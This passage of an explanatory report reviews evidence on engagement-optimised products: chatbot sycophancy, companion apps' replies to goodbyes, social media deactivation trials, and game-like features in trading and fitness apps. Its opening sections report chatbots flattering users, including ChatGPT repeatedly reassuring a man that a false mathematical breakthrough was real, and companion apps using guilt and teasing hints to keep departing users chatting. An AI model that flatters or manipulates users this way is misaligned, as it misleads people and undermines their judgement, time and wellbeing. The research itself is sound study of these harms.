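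| Participants' answers afterwards | Flattering version compared with critical version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the chatbot again for such questions | 13% higher |

The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which involved 1,605 people and used invented conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but the advice influenced them just as much.

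These experiments compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement, and they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been in the right, in which case the flattering chatbot gave them the better advice. The study measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether they later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

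Even so, the participants preferred the version that made them less willing to make peace. A company that compared the two in an ordinary A/B test would probably have launched that version.

### Assurances of a breakthrough

Flattery can also appeal to ambition. While the April update was live, a Reddit user posted screenshots of ChatGPT's response to a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the plan genius and encouraged an investment of $30,000. The exchange shows that the chatbot could praise a worthless idea and recommend spending on it, though the plan looks like a joke meant to test the chatbot and isn't evidence that anyone lost money.

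The best-documented serious case is Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed it in The New York Times in August 2025 from the full transcript. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi, then offered some mathematical ideas of his own. Over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new mathematical framework that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He wrote to warn security experts and government agencies.

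Brooks doubted the theory and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT reassured him each time. He finally described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran automatic classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement.

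The Times reporters also had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude take over the conversation partway through, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. The earlier messages evidently had a strong influence on the replies. This helps to explain why Brooks got a useful answer from Gemini in a new conversation but not by asking again in the same one. It also means the transcript can't show how much of the problem came from training on approval and how much from a chatbot continuing a story it had helped to write.

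Such cases also can't show how often this happens. Brooks's case became known because it was extreme and because he recovered and shared the transcript. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* mentions other anecdotes of delusions that ChatGPT seemed to encourage, and its author would "love to know how often this actually happens". With 500 million weekly users, something that happens to one in a million of them each week would affect 500 people a week. A few dozen published stories could therefore reflect a very low rate, or a much higher one if most people affected never tell a reporter.

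A more common case is probably less dramatic. A chatbot tells someone that her ordinary idea for a shop is excellent, and she spends a few months on it before finding out otherwise. The conversation would look like a success to the company because she gave it a thumbs-up and came back many times.

### When a companion app won't take goodbye for an answer

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. They earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most gain when users stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps replied when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers counted replies that used guilt, pressure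 or teasing hints to prolong the conversation.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%, while Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. However, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the three sets of chat records that De Freitas and colleagues checked. If users of the five apps behave similarly, between 4% and 9% of their conversations would contain such a reply.

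To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six responses. They could then leave or stay up to ten minutes longer. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both studies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
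|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Hinting at one more thing kept people in the chat six times as long as a neutral reply did, and made them no more likely to want to quit. A company that tested all six replies would probably choose this one based on both engagement and churn. People who received it were more curious but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. A second experiment with 1,160 people confirmed this. Other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back, and many people stayed briefly out of politeness.

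A user who says goodbye has stated unusually clearly that she wants to stop, which most recommender systems have to infer. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. The extra time averaged at most about 80 seconds. The participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot, so the study can't show how someone would react after a year with the same companion.

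It is also unclear whether the companies intended these replies. Flourish produced none of them, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that an app's purpose makes the difference. But a language model may also have learned such replies from romantic fiction, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai. Replika told Wired in 2025 that its companion lets people log off easily and encourages breaks. The test for exploitation used earlier doesn't depend on intent, though.

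### Levels and gifts

Some companions also use game-like rewards. Replika has given users experience points for chatting, which raise the companion's level. It has also given them coins and gems for logging in, which they can spend on clothes and furniture for the companion. Ani, a character that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had an affection score that rose as the user talked to her. Higher scores unlocked more revealing outfits.

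A relationship level mostly measures how much someone has used the app, despite its name. Unlike a streak, it doesn't have to reset, but users can't take it to another app, so they lose more by leaving the longer they have stayed. Gifts have a further appeal because the companion can thank the user for them, and the user may then be paying for approval. The goodbye experiments didn't test how strongly levels or gifts influence people.

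### Companionship and loneliness

These conversations can also benefit users. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session than before it. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group. Loneliness fell over the week in the control group as well, so the chatbot didn't cause all of the decline. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, who may have liked the chatbot more than those who dropped out.

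A longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had less clear results. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

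People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those who typed. With the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent on the chatbot at the end than those who typed. So the more engaging design didn't clearly leave people worse off. But these advantages shrank among heavy users, and an expressive voice may turn some people into heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

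Whatever the design, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw other people less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people lonelier.

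*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to using AI.

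Flattery is unlikely to be the main explanation, since 84% of participants said they used AI mostly for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. Even an accurate, candid assistant could have the same side effect, because it saves people from having to ask a colleague. However, the participants knew what they had given up, which may have affected how they described their loneliness.

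Among young people, companionship is a more common use. Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends gave it a high rating, compared with 12% of the Poles.

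Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey can't show whether the chatbots made them lonely, whether lonely people turned to chatbots, or whether something else, such as moving to a new town, caused both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the young people with AI companions must have had human friends too.

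## Evidence of harm to users' health, time and money

It is hard to tell cause from effect in most research on whether digital products harm their users, including the Gallup survey. Research on engagement optimisation has a further difficulty, because a product can harm someone for reasons unrelated to how the company tuned it.

Engagement optimisation is to blame for harm to a user only if it made things worse. For example, a student may sleep badly and feel low after a term on a video app. The app may just take up evenings she used to spend with friends, as a new hobby might, or she may have seen upsetting videos that a chronological feed would also have shown her. Optimisation would be to blame if, for instance, the app showed her more videos of people who look happier than she is because she watches those for longer, and this made her feel worse.

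### What each kind of study can show

The most direct test would give randomly chosen users a version of the same product tuned for a different goal, then compare their sleep, mood or savings with other users' months later. Instagram's trial of hidden like counts and the trial of batched notifications came close, since each changed one feature. Most companies' own tests are too short to detect harm.

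Researchers outside the companies more often pay randomly chosen people to stop using a product. These experiments measure the effect of the whole product, but can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the advertisements, friends' posts or lost time. Because each participant's friends keep using the product, the experiments also miss any harm it does by changing how the people around the participant behave.

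A natural experiment can detect these wider effects. It uses an event, such as a launch, that brings a product to some places before others for reasons unrelated to people's health. Its weakness is that the places may have differed in other ways.

Correlations are the least reliable evidence. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a randomised trial of the same people and found that the usual methods were biased in unpredictable directions. Following people through a break doesn't solve the problem if they choose whether to take it. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, adults aged 18 to 24 could opt into a week away from five platforms. The study had no randomly assigned control group, and several psychologists told The Star (*Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social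 media break*, 2025) that this design left room for bias. People who sign up for a detox probably expect to feel better after it.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomised 2,897 Facebook users and paid one group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. After the payments ended, many continued to use Facebook less, and they valued it less than before.

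The trials reported in 2025 were far larger. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of the participants $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for one, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

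| Effect of staying away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a person who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Size relative to an average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |
| Fall in daily use of the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | Too small to detect |

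The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested.

People who left Instagram in the trial spent the time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which are also tuned for engagement. The trial may therefore understate what people would gain by leaving all such apps, and it can't show how much of the gain it found came from avoiding engagement optimisation.

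Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study, and everyone who took part was willing to leave for $25 a week. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

An effect of 0.06 standard deviations is small for an individual but can matter across a population. Suppose 10% of users score below some threshold for poor emotional state. If everyone improved by 0.06, that share would fall to about 9%, or 10,000 fewer people in every million. The average improvement would be the same if one user in ten improved by 0.6 and the rest didn't change, but the two cases have very different implications for what a company or a parent should do.

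A French trial with similar results compared 1,117 people who deactivated Facebook during the 2022 presidential election with 1,129 who didn't. Those who deactivated it reported slightly higher well-being and knew less about politics, according to Scimex's *Deleting your Facebook may increase your well-being but reduce your political knowledge*. Their political polarisation didn't change.

### Asking people to cut down

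A small but influential trial from 2018 found that students who limited their use of three social media apps to ten minutes each per day became less lonely. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies in which Andrea Howard and her students at Carleton University tried to replicate this result. The first three involved 644 iPhone users under 30, and most of those given a limit were supposed to stay under 30 minutes a day for three weeks. In the fourth, the researchers gave people a 60-minute limit and sent daily reminders. None of the four studies found a meaningful improvement in well-being.

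Hardly anyone kept to the limits, though. Only 10% of those with a limit in the first three studies stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. If keeping to the limit raised a person's well-being by 0.3 standard deviations and one person in ten kept to it, the group's average would rise by 0.03. A trial would need around 35,000 people to detect that reliably. The studies are good evidence that telling young adults to cut down doesn't work, but weak evidence of what would happen if they did cut down.

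### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004 and spread college by college until it became available to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health.

The researchers compared changes in students' mental health, so differences between colleges that existed before Facebook arrived don't bias the result. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises from 10 to 13 at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 12 to 14 over the same period at one still waiting for it. The researchers would attribute the extra one-point rise at the first college to Facebook. This is correct only if the index would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges. They also compared students at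 the same college who had had access for different lengths of time, which doesn't require that assumption.

"Social Media and Mental Health" estimates that Facebook's arrival at US colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. Diagnoses of depression and use of antidepressants also rose in this group.

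Social comparison seems to be the main explanation. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, all of whom may have felt that others were having a better time. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

The study is weak evidence that engagement optimisation harms users, because early Facebook had very little of it. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the site had profiles and friends but no feed of posts. If the estimate is right, a social network can harm students without a ranking algorithm. An algorithm that shows people whatever holds their attention might lead them to compare themselves with others more, but the college data can't show whether it does.

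### Paying for everyone to leave

The deactivation trials suggest that leaving makes people feel a little better, yet researchers have to pay them to do it. One explanation is that leaving alone is different from leaving when other users do too.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Each student stated the least money they would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told students that they would later draw a random offer and make it only to those who had asked for that amount or less. This gives students a reason to answer honestly, because a student who would leave for $50 but asks for $80 would miss an offer of $60.

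The researchers then asked how much she would need to be paid, or would pay, to leave if the other participants on her campus left too. The table shows current users' average answers.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and everyone else stays | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| She leaves and the researchers offer other participants money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
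| All participants on campus leave, including her | Pays $24 | Pays $6 |

The first and last rows can both be true. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it, including her. If she alone left, she would be $79 worse off than on the campus without TikTok, because she would miss what everyone else was talking about. She would therefore pay $24 for TikTok to disappear, but would need $55, the difference between the two losses, to leave on her own. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A company that measured only how much she would need to leave would conclude that she benefits from its product.

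Not all users are trapped, and the share who are depends heavily on the question. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

The campus-wide break was also partly hypothetical. In the first version of their study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) told students that the break would go ahead if two thirds of their university signed up. For Instagram, participants put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubt about the plan probably didn't cause the result. When the researchers asked the same questions about a maps app, students didn't want to be rid of it, which suggests that the questions didn't cause the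 result either. But some students may have offered money because they disapprove of TikTok in particular.

Users can be trapped on a platform without a compulsion to use it. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather*, summarises the argument, from related research at the University of New South Wales, that a platform can keep people by making it worse to leave than to stay. Competition for likes and followers can have this effect, according to BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*, because people put more and more work into promoting themselves but gain nothing as a group. The language-league learners who doubled their points but kept the same places were in a similar position.

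Engagement optimisation could make the trap worse, for instance if an app showed people what their friends were doing without them because this had been found to bring users back. The experiment didn't vary any such feature, and Instagram could trap people even with a chronological feed.

### The dispute over teenagers

Most of these trials studied adults, but the public debate is mainly about teenagers. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch, who call their argument the case for the prosecution, think social media is unsafe for adolescents and contributed substantially to the rise in teenage depression during the 2010s (*Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause*, 2026).

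Much of Haidt and Rausch's evidence comes from teenagers. In American surveys, 45% of teenagers say social media reduces their sleep, and 25% of girls and 14% of boys say it harms their mental health. Among British 14-year-olds, girls who used it for more than five hours a day had 2.65 times the risk of depression of girls who used it for less than one hour. Haidt and Rausch also rely on a meta-analysis that pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants and found that cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Meta's own researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company later stopped the work, saying that negative news coverage had tainted the findings.

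Other researchers find small or mixed effects. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that cutting down on social media had an average benefit with an effect size of 0.088, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies and found almost no correlation between social media use and overall well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that studies following young people over time show that those who are already struggling turn to social media more often or use it differently.

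Haidt and Rausch reply that these averages combine results that should be kept separate. In Hancock's data, use correlated at 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety, but had almost no correlation with overall well-being. In Ferguson's data, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175, and breaks of more than a week made them feel better by 0.156. Someone who feels irritable for three days after quitting may well feel better by the second week.

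This reply has some merit, because combining friendship and anxiety in one measure can hide a rise in anxiety when friendship improves. But researchers who divide the data after seeing it can choose among many possible divisions. A correlation of 0.13 also accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression between people, whatever causes the correlation.

The evidence that social media causes harm is weakest for younger teenagers. The trial that Haidt and Rausch describe as especially important studied 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, and found that limiting social media to an hour a day for three weeks reduced depression and anxiety. A 13-year-old may react differently. Studies of the spread of high-speed internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States include younger people, and found that mental health got worse, especially among girls and young women. But high-speed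 internet also brings games, pornography and news, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media.

The two sides also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide which answer is more probable, because they think a child loses little by waiting until 16 for an account, while a mistaken finding of safety could do great harm. Someone who thinks isolated teenagers would lose a lot by waiting might demand stronger proof. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped. Experts may therefore reach different conclusions partly because they have read different studies.

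In an internal survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. This is strong evidence that Instagram exposes young users to serious harm, but it doesn't show that engagement optimisation is the cause, because strangers can send such messages whatever the feed is optimised for.

The World Happiness Report (2026) found that in Latin America, using platforms designed for keeping in touch was associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms that rely on algorithmically selected content tended to be associated with less. This is only a correlation, and people who choose TikTok over WhatsApp may differ in many other ways.

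### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Psychiatrists recognise few behavioural addictions. Gambling disorder is in both main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Gaming disorder is in the ICD-11, but the DSM-5-TR lists it only as a condition for further study, according to Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*. Neither manual includes social media addiction as a diagnosis.

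Researchers who favour the term "addiction" point to people who lose control of their use, feel something like withdrawal when they stop and continue despite the harm. Others reply that the evidence of true dependency rests on self-reports and unreplicated findings, and that many heavy users have no serious impairment. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, sets out both positions in remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise That* (2026). She thinks the term may fit a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously damages their lives, but not the vast majority. She adds that applying it to everyone would weaken the case against the platforms, because it shifts attention from their design to the user's diagnosis.

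Estimates of how many people have a problem depend on the definition. Eken and colleagues cite rates of 6–7% worldwide for problematic internet use and 1–10% for gaming disorder. According to Haidt and Rausch, Facebook's researchers found that compulsive use affected the sleep, work, parenting or relationships of 12.5% of its users.

Economists apply "addiction" more loosely than doctors do, to mean use that builds on past use and that people can't limit as they planned. The *Digital Addiction* experiment attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. This doesn't imply that 31% of users are ill, because people can lose a lot of time to a habit that no doctor would treat.

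In one trial, 269 Danish teenagers who spent an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media had software interrupt them with small obstacles each time they used it. One obstacle lasted six seconds. Over six weeks, their social media activity fell by 31–36%, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025). If time fell by the same proportion, they saved more than an hour a day. Anyone who really wanted to watch a video could have waited, so much of the use that stopped was probably habit. The fall was largest among the heaviest users and those with little self-control or high addiction scores, which suggests that even they could respond to a small nudge.

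### Points and prompts in trading apps

Lost money is easier to measure than lost well-being. *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), by the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, describes a test of game-like features. Researchers had 2,430 Canadians trade invented shares on a simulated platform and randomly gave some of them extra features. People who earned points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than the control group, although the points were worth almost nothing. People who saw a list of the most heavily traded shares made 14% more trades in those shares.

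Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ran a larger simulation, *Digital engagement practices* (2024). Push notifications increased trading by 11% and a prize draw by 12%.

Both experiments isolate the effect of individual features, which the social media trials can't do. But they measured trades, and someone who trades more doesn't necessarily lose money. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, examined the returns of 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Frequent traders may have been worse investors for other reasons, but trading costs explained much of the gap.

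Investors pay to trade even on an app that charges no commission, because they buy at a slightly higher price than they can sell for. Suppose a woman with $10,000 makes 100 trades of $1,000 a year and loses 0.2% on each, or $200 in total. If the app's points lead her to trade 39% more, she loses $278, and the extra $78 a year is almost 0.8% of her savings.

A list of popular shares can also lead people to buy at a bad time. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studied users of Robinhood, an American trading app. The shares these users bought most heavily each day did 4.7% worse over the next 20 trading days than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The researchers attribute this partly to the app's design and partly to its inexperienced users.

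A simulation can't show how people behave with their own savings. Fear of losing real money might make them ignore points, or real gains might make the game more exciting. But points have no obvious benefit for an investor, whereas a reminder to practise French might help a learner.

### Exercise, eating and sleep

Fitness apps can make people healthier, as the step leaderboard did for the least active students. *The Dark Side of Gamification* reports an experiment that also looked for harms. Participants used a plain fitness app, one with leaderboards and challenges, or one that let them set their own goals and explore. The game features helped people keep up their exercise. But competition also raised stress, especially among women, and increased hostility and unhealthy comparison, especially among men. These problems were milder in the app with self-set goals, so a company could keep some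 of the benefit without ranking users.

It is less certain that such apps cause compulsive exercise or disordered eating. Simpson and Mazzeo's *Calorie counting and fitness tracking technology* (2017) surveyed 493 students and found more symptoms of eating disorders among those who tracked their fitness. Levinson, Fewell and Brosof's *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (2017) surveyed 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder. About three quarters had used the calorie-counting app, and 73% of those thought it had contributed to their illness at least somewhat. People who are already anxious about their weight have more reason to download a calorie counter, so neither survey can show that apps make healthy people ill.

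In a randomised trial by Hahn and colleagues (2021), some of 200 undergraduate women counted calories with an app for about a month, and their eating, mood and anxiety didn't get worse. The trial excluded women at high risk of an eating disorder, and it would be unethical to ask them to count calories for a study. Calorie counting may therefore be harmless for most people but dangerous for the few at high risk.

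A sleep tracker's score can affect how rested people feel. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, gave 63 people with insomnia a wrist tracker and then a fake score. Those who got a bad score felt less alert and in a worse mood that day, regardless of how they had actually slept. An app that sends a sleep score every morning to bring people back could therefore make a poor sleeper's day worse. The more familiar risk is that an app keeps people up, as the Chinese video app did when it tried to get its users to go to bed.

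The clearest evidence of injury comes from *Pokémon Go*, which some people played while driving. In *Death by Pokémon GO*, Faccio and McConnell (2020) examined police reports from one Indiana county for the 148 days after the game's launch in 2016, and attributed two deaths to the game. Crashes rose disproportionately near places where players could collect items while driving, but not near places where the game didn't allow it. This difference makes another cause unlikely, though data from one county can't show how common such crashes were elsewhere.

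### Who is most exposed and who benefits

The people at greatest risk differ between products. In the 2025 trials, women aged 18 to 24 improved most after leaving Instagram, by 0.111 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. The gains from leaving Facebook were larger for people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons by age and sex, so the results need to be replicated. Heavy users didn't gain detectably more than light users, which doesn't fit well with the idea that harm simply rises with time spent.

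A product can also harm people who don't use it. On the campuses that Bursztyn and colleagues studied, 83% of students without TikTok would have paid something to have others leave it. These students get none of the entertainment and also miss out on the jokes, plans and gossip.

The same research found benefits. Facebook helped people follow the news. In the surveys that Haidt and Rausch cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel they had people who would support them through tough times. Young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher well-being than those who don't use it, according to The Washington Post's *World Happiness Report highlights social media’s negative impact, ranks Finland as happiest* (2026). This may just be because light users have fuller lives, but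 the figures don't suggest that everyone would be better off without social media.

The last column of the table shows the level of confidence that the product or feature causes the harm. Only the rows on trading and competitive fitness apps isolate a feature designed to raise engagement.

| Harm | Best design so far | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mood in adults who use Facebook or Instagram | Random payments to leave | 0.04–0.09 standard deviations | High for Facebook, moderate for Instagram |
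| Worse mental health among college students | Natural experiment, early Facebook | 0.085 standard deviations | Moderate |
| Depression in younger teenagers | Spread of fast internet, surveys | Disputed | Low to moderate |
| Pressure to use a platform one would rather see gone | Choices with real money at stake | Average user would pay $24 (TikTok) or $6 (Instagram) | Moderate for students |
| Time lost to habit | Random obstacles during use | 31–36% less activity | Moderate |
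| Excessive trading | Random features in a simulation | 11–39% more trades | High for trades, moderate for losses |
| Stress from competitive fitness apps | Random choice of app | Higher than in a plain app | Moderate |
| Disordered eating from tracking | Surveys and one small trial | None found in low-risk women | Low |
| Worse days after a bad sleep score | Random fake scores | Lower mood and alertness that day | Moderate for people with insomnia |

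## Design changes and legal action

Companies and researchers have tested several ways to make feeds and apps serve users better, from ranking posts by survey answers to interrupting people who scroll for too long. In 2026, American courts and European regulators began to demand such changes, mostly for children and mostly on social media.

### Ranking by survey answers and quality

To rank by stated preference, a platform asks a small share of its users about individual posts, for instance whether a post was worth their time. It trains a model on the answers to predict how other users would answer, and adds the prediction to the feed score with its own weight. The platform adds quality signals to the score in the same way, but they come from judgements about a post or its source, such as whether the headline is clickbait.

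The survey model that one platform described to Cunningham and colleagues predicted users' answers poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2. Even a model this weak can improve a feed, because the feed can choose from a large supply of posts. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Users' actual answers about those posts will then average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking had an advantage of only 0.06 over a chronological feed on a similar question, although the 0.35 is a calculation rather than a measurement. The gain would shrink if authors learned to write posts that only look worthwhile.

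How much engagement a company loses by demoting content depends on the content. Demoting tabloid-like videos reduced viewing on YouTube by 0.5% at first. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence of no measurable loss of engagement from demoting posts with anti-democratic attitudes.

### Letting users choose the values

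Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users decide what their feeds should favour. Their system uses 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user gives each value a positive or negative weight. To score a post, the system multiplies the strength of each value by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and novelty to −0.5. A post about a food collection that rates 5 for caring and 1 for novelty scores 4.5, while a post about a celebrity stunt that rates 0 for caring and 5 for novelty scores −2.5.

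In the first experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about values. In the second, 250 participants moved the controls themselves and watched their feeds change. Each participant then saw two unlabelled versions of their own Twitter feed, one in the new order and one in the platform's, and tried to pick the one that matched their values. People could tell the two apart, but less well when they had set several values at once.

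The two orders were almost unrelated. Across 188 feeds, they agreed on which of two posts came first for an average of 53% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random orders. This corresponds to an average Kendall's τ of 0.06, where 0 means agreement on half the pairs and 1 means agreement on all of them.

People may recognise a feed without benefiting from it. The experiments did not follow people for months to see whether they were happier or came back less often, so how much a platform would lose is unknown. Few people use feed controls. A company or government could also set the weights for everyone, a risk that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

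### Time limits, prompts and defaults

TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers in 2023, but let them continue after reaching it. Internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR reported in 2024, show that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The Danish trial that added small obstacles to teenagers' social media use cut activity by about a third. Those obstacles were no harder to get past than TikTok's limit, but they appeared every time a teenager used social media, while a daily limit appears only once a day.

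The effect of an opt-out depends even more on the default. Three months of a semi-chronological feed cut users' time on Facebook by 20%. If 2% of users chose such a feed and reacted in the same way, the total time spent on Facebook would fall by 0.4%. If the feed were the default and 90% of users kept it, the fall would be 18%. A company can therefore offer the choice and lose little usage, as long as the alternative isn't the default. GitHub's removal of its streak counters changed many people's behaviour partly because nobody had to opt out.

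### Why firms hesitate to act alone

Suppose a teenager spends an hour a day on each of two apps. If only one app limited her to 40 minutes, she would move 15 of the 20 lost minutes to the other.

| Which apps have a limit | First app | Second app | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Only the first | 40 minutes | 75 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Both | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |

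If a firm changes its design alone, a user spends a third less time on its product and a quarter more on its rival's, so she gets back only five minutes a day. Similarly, people whom researchers paid to leave Instagram moved to other apps. Meta makes the same argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), although it has an interest in getting its rivals restricted too.

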